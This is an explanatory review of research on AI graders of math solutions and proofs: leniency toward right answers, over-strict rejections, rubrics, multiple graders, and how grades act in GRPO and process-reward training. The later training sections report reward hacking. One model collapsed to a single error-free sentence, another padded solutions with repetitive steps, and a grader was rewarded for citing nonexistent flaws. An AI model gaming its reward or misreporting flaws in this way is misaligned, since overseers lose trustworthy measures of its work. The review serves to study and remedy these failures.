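The study recruited 195 American adults online, and each solved three problems and graded nine solutions. They solved 80.8% of their problems and correctly graded 74.5% of the flawed solutions with right answers, a difference of only about 6 points. They also caught more flaws than most of the models did. But their problems all came from GSM8K, while the models also graded solutions to harder problems from MATH, where the models did worse. Claude Fable 5 did better than the people at both catching flaws and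 passing sound work, even with the harder problems included.

### Does the right answer cause the leniency?

The models caught nearly every flaw when the answer was wrong, which suggests that a right answer distracts them, though the two sets also contain different kinds of flaw. Every solution with a wrong answer contains a false statement, while one with shuffled lines may not. Sun and colleagues ruled out writing style as the explanation. They made 240 new wrong-answer solutions that imitated the originals, and five recent models still caught between 88.8% and 99.6% of them.

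The graders' explanations give some evidence of bias. In one problem, Henry goes on a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. How far apart are the stops? The spoiled solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then gives 25 miles as the answer. DeepSeek-R1 noticed that the solution never subtracts 15, but decided the student must have done this "internally" and gave full marks.

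A stronger test changes the answer but not the reasoning. Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that an open-weight model had passed and added 1 to a number in the final answer. They ran the model on the altered text and recorded its activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) at the position of the answer. Then they gave the model the original text but substituted the recorded activations at that position, so that it processed the right answer as if it were the wrong one. Across four models, this changed 52% to 86% of verdicts from "correct" to "incorrect". Changing the answer in the text had a similar effect.

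The reasoning was the same in both versions, so the answer must have changed the verdict. But this doesn't show that the right answer had kept the grader from noticing the flaw, because even a grader that reads only the answer should fail a solution whose answer is off by 1. In one example, a solution simplified an algebraic expression by appealing to invented principles. GPT-oss-20B passed it when the answer began with 21a⁵ and failed it when the answer began with 22a⁵, but it objected only to the wrong coefficient, not to the invented principles. Some of the other verdicts may also have changed only because the new answer was wrong. Either way, the original pass depended heavily on the answer.

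Another analysis suggests that a model's activations can reflect a flaw even when the model passes the solution. The team trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to predict whether the reasoning was sound. For GPT-oss-20B, the probe classified 84% of the shuffled solutions correctly, while the model caught only 23%. The model may have passed the others because it was biased towards the answer, or because it treated the disorder as harmless.

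### Are the planted flaws really flaws?

It would often be defensible to treat the disorder as harmless. One of the shuffled solutions is for a problem that asks how many hours Jake watched on Friday, given that he watched a 52-hour show over five days. The solution starts by adding 22 and 11, and where those numbers come from is clear only later, but every equation is true. GPT-5.4 described the order as "not ideal" and gave full marks. Strictly speaking, the first line is a flawed step because nothing before it supports it, but a reader can fix the solution by reordering the lines. Henry's solution needs only the line 40 − 15 = 25 to fix it. First Proof's referees would presumably have passed both.

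Of the 1,001 flawed solutions, 487 have shuffled or missing steps. A grader who forgave all of these on principle and caught every other flaw would score 51%, about the same as GPT-5. So a low score alone doesn't show that a grader is careless.

The instructions weaken this defence for shuffled steps. They included an example solution with its lines out of order, marked 1 out of 3, so a grader who passed such work was ignoring a clear precedent. They had no example of a missing step, although they listed "logical leaps" among the significant errors. They also defined full marks as answering all parts of the question "accurately and completely", which sounds like a standard for answers.

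People received the same examples and marking scale, and their accuracy on missing steps was close to chance. Either such gaps are easy to overlook or many readers don't think they matter, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two. Failing a solution for a gap is fairer if the solver knew the rule. For the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues told the models not to skip computations and warned them that a judge would assume they couldn't explain any step they left unexplained.

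When a necessary premise is removed, the question no longer has an answer, so the "right" answer is right only for the original question. A solver who invents the missing premise has made a serious error that a grader should catch, but hasn't reached a correct answer by luck.

Circular arguments are the clearest flaws in the set, and most of the models caught them, but one of the study's examples is debatable. In it, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. The solution says that he must have 20 trucks because of a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", and adds that 20 is the number that, when doubled for the cars, completes the set of 60. GPT-6 Astra gave this full marks. Sun and colleagues object that the model credited the student with an equation the student never wrote. But 20 + 40 equals 60, and the problem has only one solution, so the sentence about doubling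 contains most of a proof.

The problems are also easy enough for a model to solve before it reads the solution, so it may just compare answers instead of checking the argument. A grader of proofs can't do this, because the problem already states the conclusion.

### When there is no answer to compare

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on 888 model-written proofs from university courses and doctoral exams. Experts with doctoral-level training read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors, which invalidate the whole argument, from recoverable ones that a small correction would fix. Eleven models then judged the same proofs. The table shows five of these models, all from 2026 except GPT-5.2 (2025).

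| Grader | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% |

Claude Opus 4.8 had no answer key, yet it accepted 62% of the invalid proofs, so bias towards right answers can't be the whole explanation for lenient grading. These models would probably make fewer errors on ordinary proofs, because the team deliberately kept plausible proofs on which a smaller model gave inconsistent verdicts.

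A grader can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason when it rejects an invalid proof. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) complained in *FindTheFlaws* that studies of AI oversight rarely checked whether judges had found the real problem. Kong and colleagues checked this by having another model compare each grader's explanation with the experts' analysis. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% with an acceptable explanation. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore rested on a wrong or incomplete objection.

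Models that were better at writing proofs were also better at rejecting invalid ones. On 31 problems used for both tasks, the rank correlation across the eleven models was 0.78, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The models that wrote better proofs also tended to accept fewer valid ones, though that correlation was weaker, at −0.49.

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven graders with human experts on 272 problems at a similar level. Five models, mostly from 2025, wrote the proofs. The 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking them from 0 to 1, with 0.9 as the pass mark.

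| Grader | Proofs passed | Bad proofs passed | Good proofs failed | Wrong verdicts overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7% | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 9% | 18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2% | 26% |

The figures without decimals follow from the others. For example, if GPT-5.2 Pro passed 74.1% of all proofs and 38.0% of the bad ones, it must have failed about 9% of the good ones.

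DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts', which Gonzalez and colleagues count as the best alignment. But it misjudged about one proof in five. Its pass rate came close because many of its false acceptances and false rejections cancelled out. A grader who passed every proof would have been wrong on 32%, a higher error rate than even Llama 4 Maverick's.

One of the study's examples concerns numbers of the form a + b√5, where a and b are fractions, and maps from these numbers to themselves that preserve addition and multiplication. A proof needed the fact that such a map leaves every fraction unchanged, but its argument for that fact assumed it. The expert gave half marks. All seven model graders missed the circular step, and several gave full marks. Their mistake is less serious than it sounds, because the missing argument is short. The map must send 1 to 1, so it leaves whole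 numbers unchanged, and therefore fractions too.

The model graders' marks are much harder to excuse in another example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 restated a theorem, said it would prove both directions separately, and stopped mid-word. The experts gave such fragments 0, while five model graders gave this one between 0.5 and 0.75. None of those marks is a pass, but under a part-credit policy the model would have earned at least half the marks for little more than restating the theorem.

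### Failing sound work

GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs in AdvancedMathBench, nearly as many as the 112 invalid ones it accepted. Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of the 95 rejections to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission or unusual notation as a substantive error. In QEDBench, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 marked proofs in complex analysis about 0.15 lower than the experts did, probably because the models deducted marks for omitted routine steps and the experts did not.

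Experts can disagree about how much detail a proof needs, so it helps to use a subject where a computer can check whether a step is valid. *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest* (Yasir, Li and colleagues, 2026) used propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". The exercises came from a university course's online tutor that allows only 15 rules of inference, so a program could list every valid next step.

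Suppose the premises are A, B and "if A then C", and a student has to prove C. The best next step is to derive C. Deriving "A and B" is valid but brings the proof no closer to C, and deriving "not B" is incorrect. Seven models each played the student at 516 points in such proofs, then marked their own steps as optimal, valid but not optimal, or incorrect.

They recognised optimal steps almost perfectly. The table shows what happened with the others.

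| Model | Valid alternatives marked incorrect | Incorrect steps marked valid |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 91.1% | 6.5% |
| Qwen 3 | 54.7% | 28.3% |
| o3 | 40.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.6% | 28.7% |
| Mistral Large | 26.3% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.1% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.8% | 70.6% |

Llama rejected almost every step that differed from the expected one, while Gemini accepted most of them. No model was good at telling which of these steps were valid. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

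The study has other limits as a guide to grading proofs. Each model marked only its own steps, so some of the leniency may be a preference for its own reasoning. A valid step that leads nowhere also differs somewhat from an unusual proof that works, and a marker who called such a step incorrect may have been judging whether it was a good move. The "incorrect" steps include true lines for which the student cited the wrong rule, so some of the steps that markers wrongly accepted were true by luck.

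A grader can also fail a good proof because of what comes before it. Ma and colleagues found that ProofGrader gave near-zero scores to some solutions that began with a failed attempt, then started again and finished correctly. The human experts marked only the final argument.

### Hiding the answer

The simplest remedy for bias towards the answer is to tell the grader to ignore the answer. Sun and colleagues tried this by prompting their four open-weight models to fail any solution with a gap or invalid step, even if the final number was right. All four were still much worse at grading flawed solutions with right answers than at grading sound ones.

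Removing the answer from the solution goes further, but the evidence for it is indirect. The swap experiments show that verdicts depend on the answer, but they don't show that graders read more carefully without one. On an easy problem, a grader can still work out the answer and check whether the visible steps lead towards it. The method doesn't apply to proofs, which have no separate final answer to remove.

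Altering the final number in a solution could be a useful way to audit a grader, but not to assign marks, because a wrong number deserves to lose some. An auditor would alter a solution that the grader has already passed and have it graded again. If the grader objects only to the new number, it still hasn't found any fault in the reasoning. Doing this with solutions that contain known flaws would show how often the grader overlooks them.

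### Reference solutions and rubrics

The evidence for reference solutions is better. *RefGrader* (2025) reports that models grading in a single pass gave too many marks to weak and partly correct olympiad proofs. A multi-step workflow with several reference solutions did substantially better. Ma and colleagues also found that their grader improved with a reference solution and a marking scheme. In 80% of the 20 proofs on which grades differed most, they found that polished presentation hid a fundamental error.

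A reference solution can also make a grader less likely to accept other methods. Yasir and colleagues showed their markers either the expected next line alone or the full step, with its rule and premises. The extra information made almost no difference on average, but the effect varied between models. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen 3's score for recognising valid alternatives fell from 0.58 to 0.42 and Mistral's from 0.58 to 0.47, while o3's rose from 0.48 to 0.55. To keep graders open to other methods, a grading prompt reproduced in *QED-Nano* (2026) calls the reference "an anchor for sufficiency, not exclusivity". This is sensible, but the shuffled solutions showed that models don't always follow such instructions.

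Changing the rubric had little effect in QEDBench, which gave GPT-5.2 Pro two detailed rubrics for each problem. One allowed standard graduate theorems, and the other penalised any advanced theorem that the solver hadn't derived. The experts had marked with the first rubric in mind, so the model's agreement with them should have fallen noticeably under the second, but the correlation only dropped from 0.69 to 0.67. This suggests that the model marked largely by its own standard whichever rubric it had. The comparison had no condition without a rubric, so it doesn't show that rubrics are useless.

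### Several graders

Asking for several opinions helps only if the graders make different mistakes. Kong and colleagues trained their own grader, ran it eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if all eight runs did. In a single run, it accepted 81.4% of valid proofs and rejected 77.0% of invalid ones. If the runs had been independent, all eight would have accepted a valid proof only about a fifth of the time:

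0.814⁸ ≈ 0.19

The actual figure was 79.4%, so the eight runs mostly agreed with one another, whether they were right or wrong. This is why the rule did so little harm to valid proofs and helped only moderately with invalid ones. It rejected 85.0% of the invalid proofs, while eight independent runs would have caught virtually all of them.

The same dependence appears outside mathematics. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) looked at majority votes among copies of the same model. Predictions of the panel's accuracy were typically off by 8 or 9 percentage points when they assumed independent errors, and by less than 1 point when they allowed for shared errors.

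A second grader who sees the first one's verdict may repeat its mistakes. In one of the logic exercises, a student went from "it is not the case that both not-G and B" to "G and B". This is invalid, since the premise also holds when G is true and B is false. The first marker praised the step. A second, who had that feedback and the full expert step, called it "a good attempt" and suggested a different rule, without saying that the step was wrong. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports a similar effect in a test of agents that check software tasks. Two graders confirmed that a database transfer had moved all 200 rows, but the one that had received a false warning from a supposed expert still gave it a failing verdict. Graders should therefore reach their verdicts separately before the verdicts are compared.

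### Training a grader on expert marks

The largest measured improvement came from training. Kong and colleagues started with a small open model that accepted 76.1% of valid proofs and rejected 51.6% of invalid ones. They rewarded it both for correct verdicts and for explanations that matched the experts', which worked better than rewarding verdicts alone.

Adding more expert-marked proofs then made the grader reject too much, because the team had chosen difficult cases, most of which contained errors. It rejected 79.8% of invalid proofs but accepted only 56.8% of valid ones. To correct this, the team had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' corrections, and added about 1,200 of the repaired proofs to the training data. That produced the grader that accepted 81.4% of valid proofs and rejected 77.0% of invalid ones in a single run. On the same test, GPT-5.5 accepted 63.2% and rejected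 80.0%.

The test had only 94 proofs. If about half were invalid, the further gain from running the grader eight times, from 77.0% to 85.0%, is about four proofs. These proofs weren't in the grader's training data, but other proofs of the same theorems may have been, so the grader might do worse on new problems.

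## When the grade selects or trains a model

If a developer uses a grader to choose among many solutions, a grading mistake can decide which one the user sees. In training, a mistake can change how the model solves other problems. False acceptances and false rejections have different consequences in these uses, so a grader's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether it suits either one.

### Choosing from many solutions

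A developer can have a model write many solutions to a problem and keep the one that the grader scores highest. Rejecting a sound solution does little harm here, provided the model has also written sound solutions that the grader recognises. Accepting a flawed solution matters more, because a search through many solutions also finds flawed ones that the grader mistakes for sound. Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions to a hard problem and only 10 are sound. A grader that passes all 10 and 2% of the rest will pass about 20 flawed solutions, so about two-thirds of the solutions it passes will be flawed.

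Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) saw a mild form of this in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They had a version of GPT-4 write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from MATH, and trained two graders to choose among them. One grader was trained only on whether final answers were right, and the other on human judgments of each step. On the easiest problems, the answer-trained grader did slightly worse when it had more solutions to choose from, because the larger pool contained more wrong solutions that it rated highly. The step-trained grader did not get worse when choosing from the same solutions.

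### Rewarding the final answer

In training, a grade acts on every solution the model writes, not just on the winner. A common method of reinforcement learning, called GRPO, handles each problem in four steps:

1. The model writes several solutions.
2. A program gives each solution a reward, such as 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the solution's "advantage".
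4. Training adjusts the model so that every word of a solution with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and every word of one with a negative advantage becomes less likely.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the functional equation whose only solution is g(x) = 5x. One attempt proves that no other function works. Three try only straight lines, as o3 did, and also answer 5x. The other four get a wrong answer. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so every right answer gets an advantage of +1 and every wrong one gets −1. Training reinforces each of the three guesses as strongly as the proof, so three-quarters of the reinforcement goes to guessing. If one of the wrong answers came from a sound argument with a slip in the last line, training would discourage its sound steps too.

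The table compares this with two other rewards for the same eight attempts. The part-credit scheme gives 7 marks for the proof, 1 for a guess and 0 for a wrong answer.

| Reward | The proof | Each right guess | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | +1.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| All or nothing | +2.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Part credit | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

Part credit seems best here, since it discourages the guess slightly but still ranks it above a wrong answer. But when a problem is too hard for the model, part credit can encourage guessing as much as answer-only scoring does. Suppose the eight attempts consist of four guesses and four wrong answers. All-or-nothing marking gives every attempt zero, so the model learns nothing. Part credit gives each guess 1 mark out of 7, so the average reward is 0.5 marks and the standard deviation is 0.5. GRPO divides by the standard deviation,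 which gives each guess an advantage of +1, the same as under answer-only scoring. A single mark for a bare answer can therefore matter much more in GRPO training than in an exam.

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, put the problem with answer rewards into a formula. Let α be the probability that the model reasons validly, and ε the probability that flawed reasoning reaches the right answer anyway. If valid reasoning always gives the right answer, the average reward is

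α + ε(1 − α)

A model can raise its average reward by reasoning soundly more often or by reaching the correct answer more often through fallacious arguments. If α, the share of problems it reasons through soundly, is 50%, and ε, the share of its fallacious arguments that reach the correct answer, is 10%, the average reward is 0.55. Raising only α to 60% increases the reward to 0.64. Raising only ε to 30% increases it to 0.65 without improving the reasoning.

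In one of their examples, four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, but one is counterfeit and may be too heavy or too light. The task is to work out how many weighings on a balance it takes to find the counterfeit. The model began by weighing the 1 and 2 gram coins against the 3 and 5 gram coins. That puts 3 grams against 8, so the balance tips the same way unless the counterfeit is at least 5 grams too heavy. The model drew conclusions from this useless weighing and answered 2, which is correct. Weighing 1 and 2 against 3, and then 2 and 3 against 5, does identify the coin. A reward based only on the answer reinforces the useless weighing as much as the valid method.

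The formula also implies that answer rewards should work well when flawed reasoning rarely reaches the correct answer. If ε stays fixed, each extra percentage point of valid reasoning adds 1 − ε points to the average reward. That is nearly a full point when ε is close to zero, but only half a point on a yes/no question where a guess is right half the time. Problems with answers that are hard to guess therefore make better training material as well as better tests.

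Some of Ye and colleagues' measurements support the optimistic reading. A Claude model judged the reasoning flawed in 26% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's right answers before training, and in 8% after training with answer rewards alone. The two groups of solutions came from different sets of problems, which may explain part of the drop, but the result is still a reason not to assume that answer rewards always make reasoning worse.

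### Scoring each step

A process reward model scores every step, so it can in principle credit the sound steps of a failed solution and penalise the bad steps of one that reaches the right answer by luck. Training it requires labelled steps. Lightman and colleagues paid people to label about 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral, where "neutral" covered steps that were valid but unhelpful or subtly misleading. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a cheaper method, in which a model continues the solution many times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. *LeanPRM* (2026) bases its step labels on the proof assistant Lean.

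These labels don't all measure the same thing. A careful person would give a negative label to a false remark that nothing depends on, but the method that scores a step by its continuations would give it a high score, because most of them would still reach the right answer. That method could also give a low score to a valid step that leads the model into a dead end.

To compare whole solutions, a developer also has to combine the step scores into one number. Suppose solution A reaches the right answer in 20 steps. Nineteen of them score 0.98, and one, a redundant bad step, scores 0.05. Solution B reaches a wrong answer in 20 steps that each score 0.9.

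| Rule | A (right answer) | B (wrong answer) | A without the bad step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| Minimum | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Average | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The product and the minimum both select B, so two of the three rules reject the right answer because of one harmless flaw. If the scores are independent probabilities that each step is correct, the product is the probability that every step is correct. That probability is reasonably low for A, which almost certainly contains a bad step, but it isn't the probability that A's answer is right.

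A scores highest under the average, but not for a good reason, since it would still score 0.93 if the argument depended on the bad step. None of the three rules accounts for whether later steps depend on the bad one. If a grader could recognise the redundant step and delete it, A would score highest under all three.

Every extra step lowers the product of the step scores, so a proof with 100 steps that each score 0.98 gets only 0.13. If the grade is the average instead, a model can hide a bad step by padding the proof. Four steps at 0.98 and one at 0.05 average 0.79, but adding 15 empty remarks that score 0.98 each raises the average to 0.93.

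The choice of rule for combining step scores made little difference in Lightman and colleagues' results. Their step-trained grader chose a right answer for 78.2% of the problems using the product of the step scores and 77.6% using the minimum, a difference of three problems out of 500. The grader had 1,860 solutions per problem to choose from, so there was probably often one with a right answer and no low-scoring step. A developer with only a handful of solutions per problem can't count on that.

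### Mistakes that the solver corrects

A solver who writes 7 × 13 = 81 and then corrects it to 91 can still prove that 91 is not prime, but many step labels don't account for such corrections. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had annotators mark the first major mistake in each solution and counted every later step as incorrect. That rule counts both the correction and the right answer that follows as incorrect, so a model trained with it gets no reward for fixing its mistakes.

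In most of their labelling, Lightman and colleagues stopped at the first bad step. This saved money and made the comparison with answer-only labels fairer. They also argued that, without an answer key, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to finding its first mistake. That is true only if solvers never recover from mistakes. A grader trained on such labels gets hardly any examples of corrections, so its score for one is largely a guess.

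The rule for combining step scores can make matters worse. If the rule takes the lowest score and the false line gets 0.05, the overall score can't rise above 0.05, however good the correction is. If the rule takes only the last step's score, the overall score can recover. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) uses the last step's score for Skywork, a process reward model that estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, and the lowest score for a Qwen process reward model that looks for the first error.

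A failed trial is not a mistake. In one of Lightman's examples, the task is to find the odd number t between 0 and 23 for which t(t + 2) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23. The solution shows that (t + 1)² must leave a remainder of 2. It tries t + 1 = 3, which fails, and then t + 1 = 5, which satisfies this condition but makes t even. It then tries −5 instead and gets t = 17. Every line is true, and the step-trained grader rightly accepted the solution. A grader that penalised dead ends would discourage the kind of search that found the answer.

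For long, exploratory solutions, the simplest policy is to mark only the final version and ignore the draft, as the experts who marked ProofBench did when a solver started again. This suits a reader who wants a proof, but the grade then provides no direct information about how the model reached it.

### Early comparisons

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, compared the two kinds of feedback on the school word problems in GSM8K. One model learned from final answers alone, by training on its own solutions that reached the correct answer. Another learned to imitate solutions written by people. The two models had similar error rates on final answers, 23.5% and 22.3%, but human raters found a bad step in 19.8% of the first model's correct answers and 11.4% of the second's.

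Adding trained graders improved both. The best model trained directly on final answers, with a grader to choose among its solutions, had flawed reasoning in 12.4% of its right answers, compared with 3.8% for a model trained on step scores. The step-trained model also got fewer answers wrong (12.9% against 16.6%), but it had the advantage of starting from human-written solutions.

The figures for reasoning are rough, because the raters often disagreed. The rates fell to 2.1% and 0.5% if a step counted as bad only when both raters objected, and rose to 22.8% and 7.1% if one objection was enough. Some of the flaws were also trivial. In one problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly calculated 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12, but wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every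 day". Uesato and colleagues chose this as an example of bad reasoning, but only the wording is wrong.

Most surprisingly, a grader they trained only on whether final answers were right agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. They suggest that recognising good steps was easier for it than working out the answer. Training a model on this grader's scores, instead of on the answer key, cut the share of right answers that had flawed reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%. So answer labels can teach a grader to check reasoning, at least in school arithmetic, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers. On problems where bad steps often lead to right answers, the same training would label many bad steps as good.

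Lightman and colleagues found a clearer gain in answers. On 234 questions from recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the step-trained grader chose a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained one. The two graders had learned from different sets of solutions, but step labels also did better in a smaller experiment with matched data. In that experiment, a strong grader that called a solution correct only if every step passed produced better training labels than the answer key did, which is some evidence about the effect of lucky answers. But the team measured only final answers and didn't train the model that wrote the solutions, so the work doesn't show whether step rewards improve a model's reasoning.

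### Gaming the step scores

Tiwari and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on problems from the 2024 AIME, rewarding it only for step scores and not for the answer. With the Skywork grader, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the share of right answers never exceeded 4%. Training also raised the average score of the model's solutions to new problems from 0.246 to 0.641. When the team reworded some of these solutions without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain came from style.

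With the Qwen grader, the reward reached its maximum within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write only one sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no error, so its minimum step score is perfect. In the earlier example, a one-line solution that scored 0.99 would beat both A and B under every rule.

AIME problems are far too difficult for a model of that size, so it had almost no chance of earning a high reward by solving them. A stronger model on easier problems might have done better, but the collapse to one sentence shows that a reward for avoiding errors also needs to require an answer.

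Ye and colleagues tested a reward that added the average step score to the answer reward. The model learned to write ever longer solutions padded with repetitive steps, and it got fewer answers right than with the answer reward alone. *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using process reward models as the main reward, because a model can exploit their systematic quirks. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that a learned step grader brings back the weaknesses that checking answers against a key had removed. Fluent writing doesn't affect an answer key, though the key may be wrong.

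### Filtering instead of rewarding

Ye and colleagues got better results by using step scores only to decide which solutions to train on. Their method, PROF, has the model write more solutions than it needs and sorts them by whether the answer is right. Among solutions with right answers, it keeps those with the highest average step scores. Among those with wrong answers, it keeps either a random selection or the ones with the lowest scores. Keeping the lowest-scored ones avoids penalizing a mostly sound solution that ended in a slip. The reward still depends only on the answer. The table gives the average percentage of right answers on five benchmarks.

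| Starting model | Answer reward | Step scores added to the reward | PROF, filtering right answers | PROF, filtering both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

Filtering only the right answers helped all three models. Filtering both right and wrong answers made the Llama model slightly worse, perhaps because the Qwen-based grader was less reliable on solutions from another model family. The 7B model's reasoning also improved. A Claude model found flaws in 6% of its right answers after training with PROF, compared with 8% after training with answer rewards alone. Both gains are small. PROF also needs more computing to write and score the extra solutions, but it kept its lead when the methods were compared using equal amounts of computing.

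The step scores were not especially good at finding lucky answers. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the 7B model's right answers removed 66% of the flawed ones, compared with 50% if half were discarded at random. The flawed share of the rest fell only from 26% to about 18%. Such a weak signal is safer to use in a filter than in a reward. If the grader wrongly gives a sound solution a low score, a filter leaves it out of training, whereas a reward based on that score could train the model to avoid it.

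### Rewarding the whole argument

Other teams have graded the whole derivation at once. Mang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a grader that scores each solution from 0 to 10 against a rubric for that problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics to target the types of flaw the team had found. The team compared the trained model with a copy rewarded for correct answers.

The paper's main measure counts a problem as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts has both a right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepts. On the 2024 AIME, the answer-trained model solved 26.7% of the problems by this measure and the rubric-trained model solved 62.6%. Counting right answers alone, they solved about 58% and 84%, so both answers and reasoning improved. Miracle steps, in which the right result appears without justification, fell from 175 cases to 50. Harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, apparently because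 the rubric-trained model wrote out more of its reasoning and so had more chances to make them. A grader that failed every solution with an error would penalize the better model for these extra errors.

The 62.6% is probably too high, because even a careful judge makes mistakes over 1,024 attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 3% of flawed solutions. If a model reaches the right answer to a problem by luck 100 times, that judge has about a 95% chance of passing at least one. But such mistakes would have helped the answer-trained model too, so they don't readily explain the gap between the two models. A more serious concern is that Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the examples that the grader learned from and judged the final results. Human checks found no sign that it favoured the rubric-trained model. The team acknowledges that some of the improvement may still come from Gemini's mathematical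 knowledge rather than from the rubrics.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade proofs without a reference solution. The grader lists the problems it finds and gives 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. At first the team rewarded it only for matching experts' scores. It could then earn full reward by giving a bad proof the correct score while citing a flaw that wasn't there, so the grader itself could reach a correct answer for a false reason. They therefore trained another model to check whether the reported flaws were real. After they added this check to the reward, the average quality of the grader's reports, as measured by the same checking model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores remained as accurate as before.

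The model that writes the proofs also has to assess its own work. Its reward is

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)

A worthless proof earns up to 0.24 if the model admits it is worthless, and nothing if the model calls it complete. A proof worth 0.5 earns up to 0.62 with an honest assessment, but at most 0.50 if the model claims full marks. First Proof's negative marks serve a similar purpose, but here the model can earn something for a failed proof by explaining what is wrong with it.

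The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Human experts marked these solutions, so the results don't depend on the team's own grader. They are good evidence that a model can learn to write sound proofs from this kind of reward, but they don't show how much of the success came from the reward. The system also searched heavily, starting with 64 proofs per problem, checking each 64 times and refining the best for up to 16 rounds, and the team didn't train a matching model on final answers for comparison.

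*QED-Nano* (2026) reports results for each stage of training a small model. The model first imitated proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, then trained on its own proofs, with marks out of 7 as the reward. The table gives its percentage scores on ProofBench and on the proof and answer benchmarks of Luong and colleagues.

| Stage | ProofBench | Luong's proof problems | Luong's answer problems |
|---|---|---|---|
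| Starting model | 19.5 | 20.4 | 55.8 |
| After imitation | 33.3 | 39.5 | 57.5 |
| After rewards for proofs | 44.9 | 40.0 | 67.5 |

The last stage raised the answer score by 10 points, although the training included no answer-only questions. Learning to write better proofs apparently also helped the model find right answers. Proof scores improved less consistently, rising nearly 12 points on one benchmark and hardly at all on the other. An experienced human marker read a sample of the proofs and found no clear sign that the model was gaming its grader. This experiment also had no matching model trained on answer rewards.

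### Sound work that the grader doesn't recognise

As a model improves, it may start to write arguments unlike any its grader has seen. Mang and colleagues warn that a fixed grader may then undervalue new but valid reasoning. This can be hard to reverse in training, because a false rejection makes the model less likely to use the method again, and once the model stops using it, the grader has no further chance to accept it. Rewarding only the final answer avoids this problem, since an unfamiliar method that reaches the right answer earns full reward. It also needs much less labelling. Uesato and colleagues estimate that a final answer takes one to four tokens per question, compared with hundreds for a written solution.

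Shao and colleagues deal with the problem by retraining the grader as the prover improves. They grade each new proof many times, check the reported flaws, and use the results as training labels. In the last two rounds, these automatic labels replaced all human labels, and in spot checks they matched expert opinion well. The method depends on at least some of the runs judging an unfamiliar argument correctly. If every run misjudges it in the same way, retraining will reinforce the error.

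A reward from Lean doesn't depend on whether a proof is familiar, but it gives no credit for partial progress. Ulusan and colleagues tested whether models could judge that progress by scoring Lean proofs one at a time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored the correct proof above an incorrect one in only 70.1% of pairs.

When a solution has the right answer but low step scores, either the model reached the answer by luck or the grader failed to recognise a sound argument. It isn't safe to treat the two cases alike in training, so a team that can get only a little expert marking should probably use it on these solutions.
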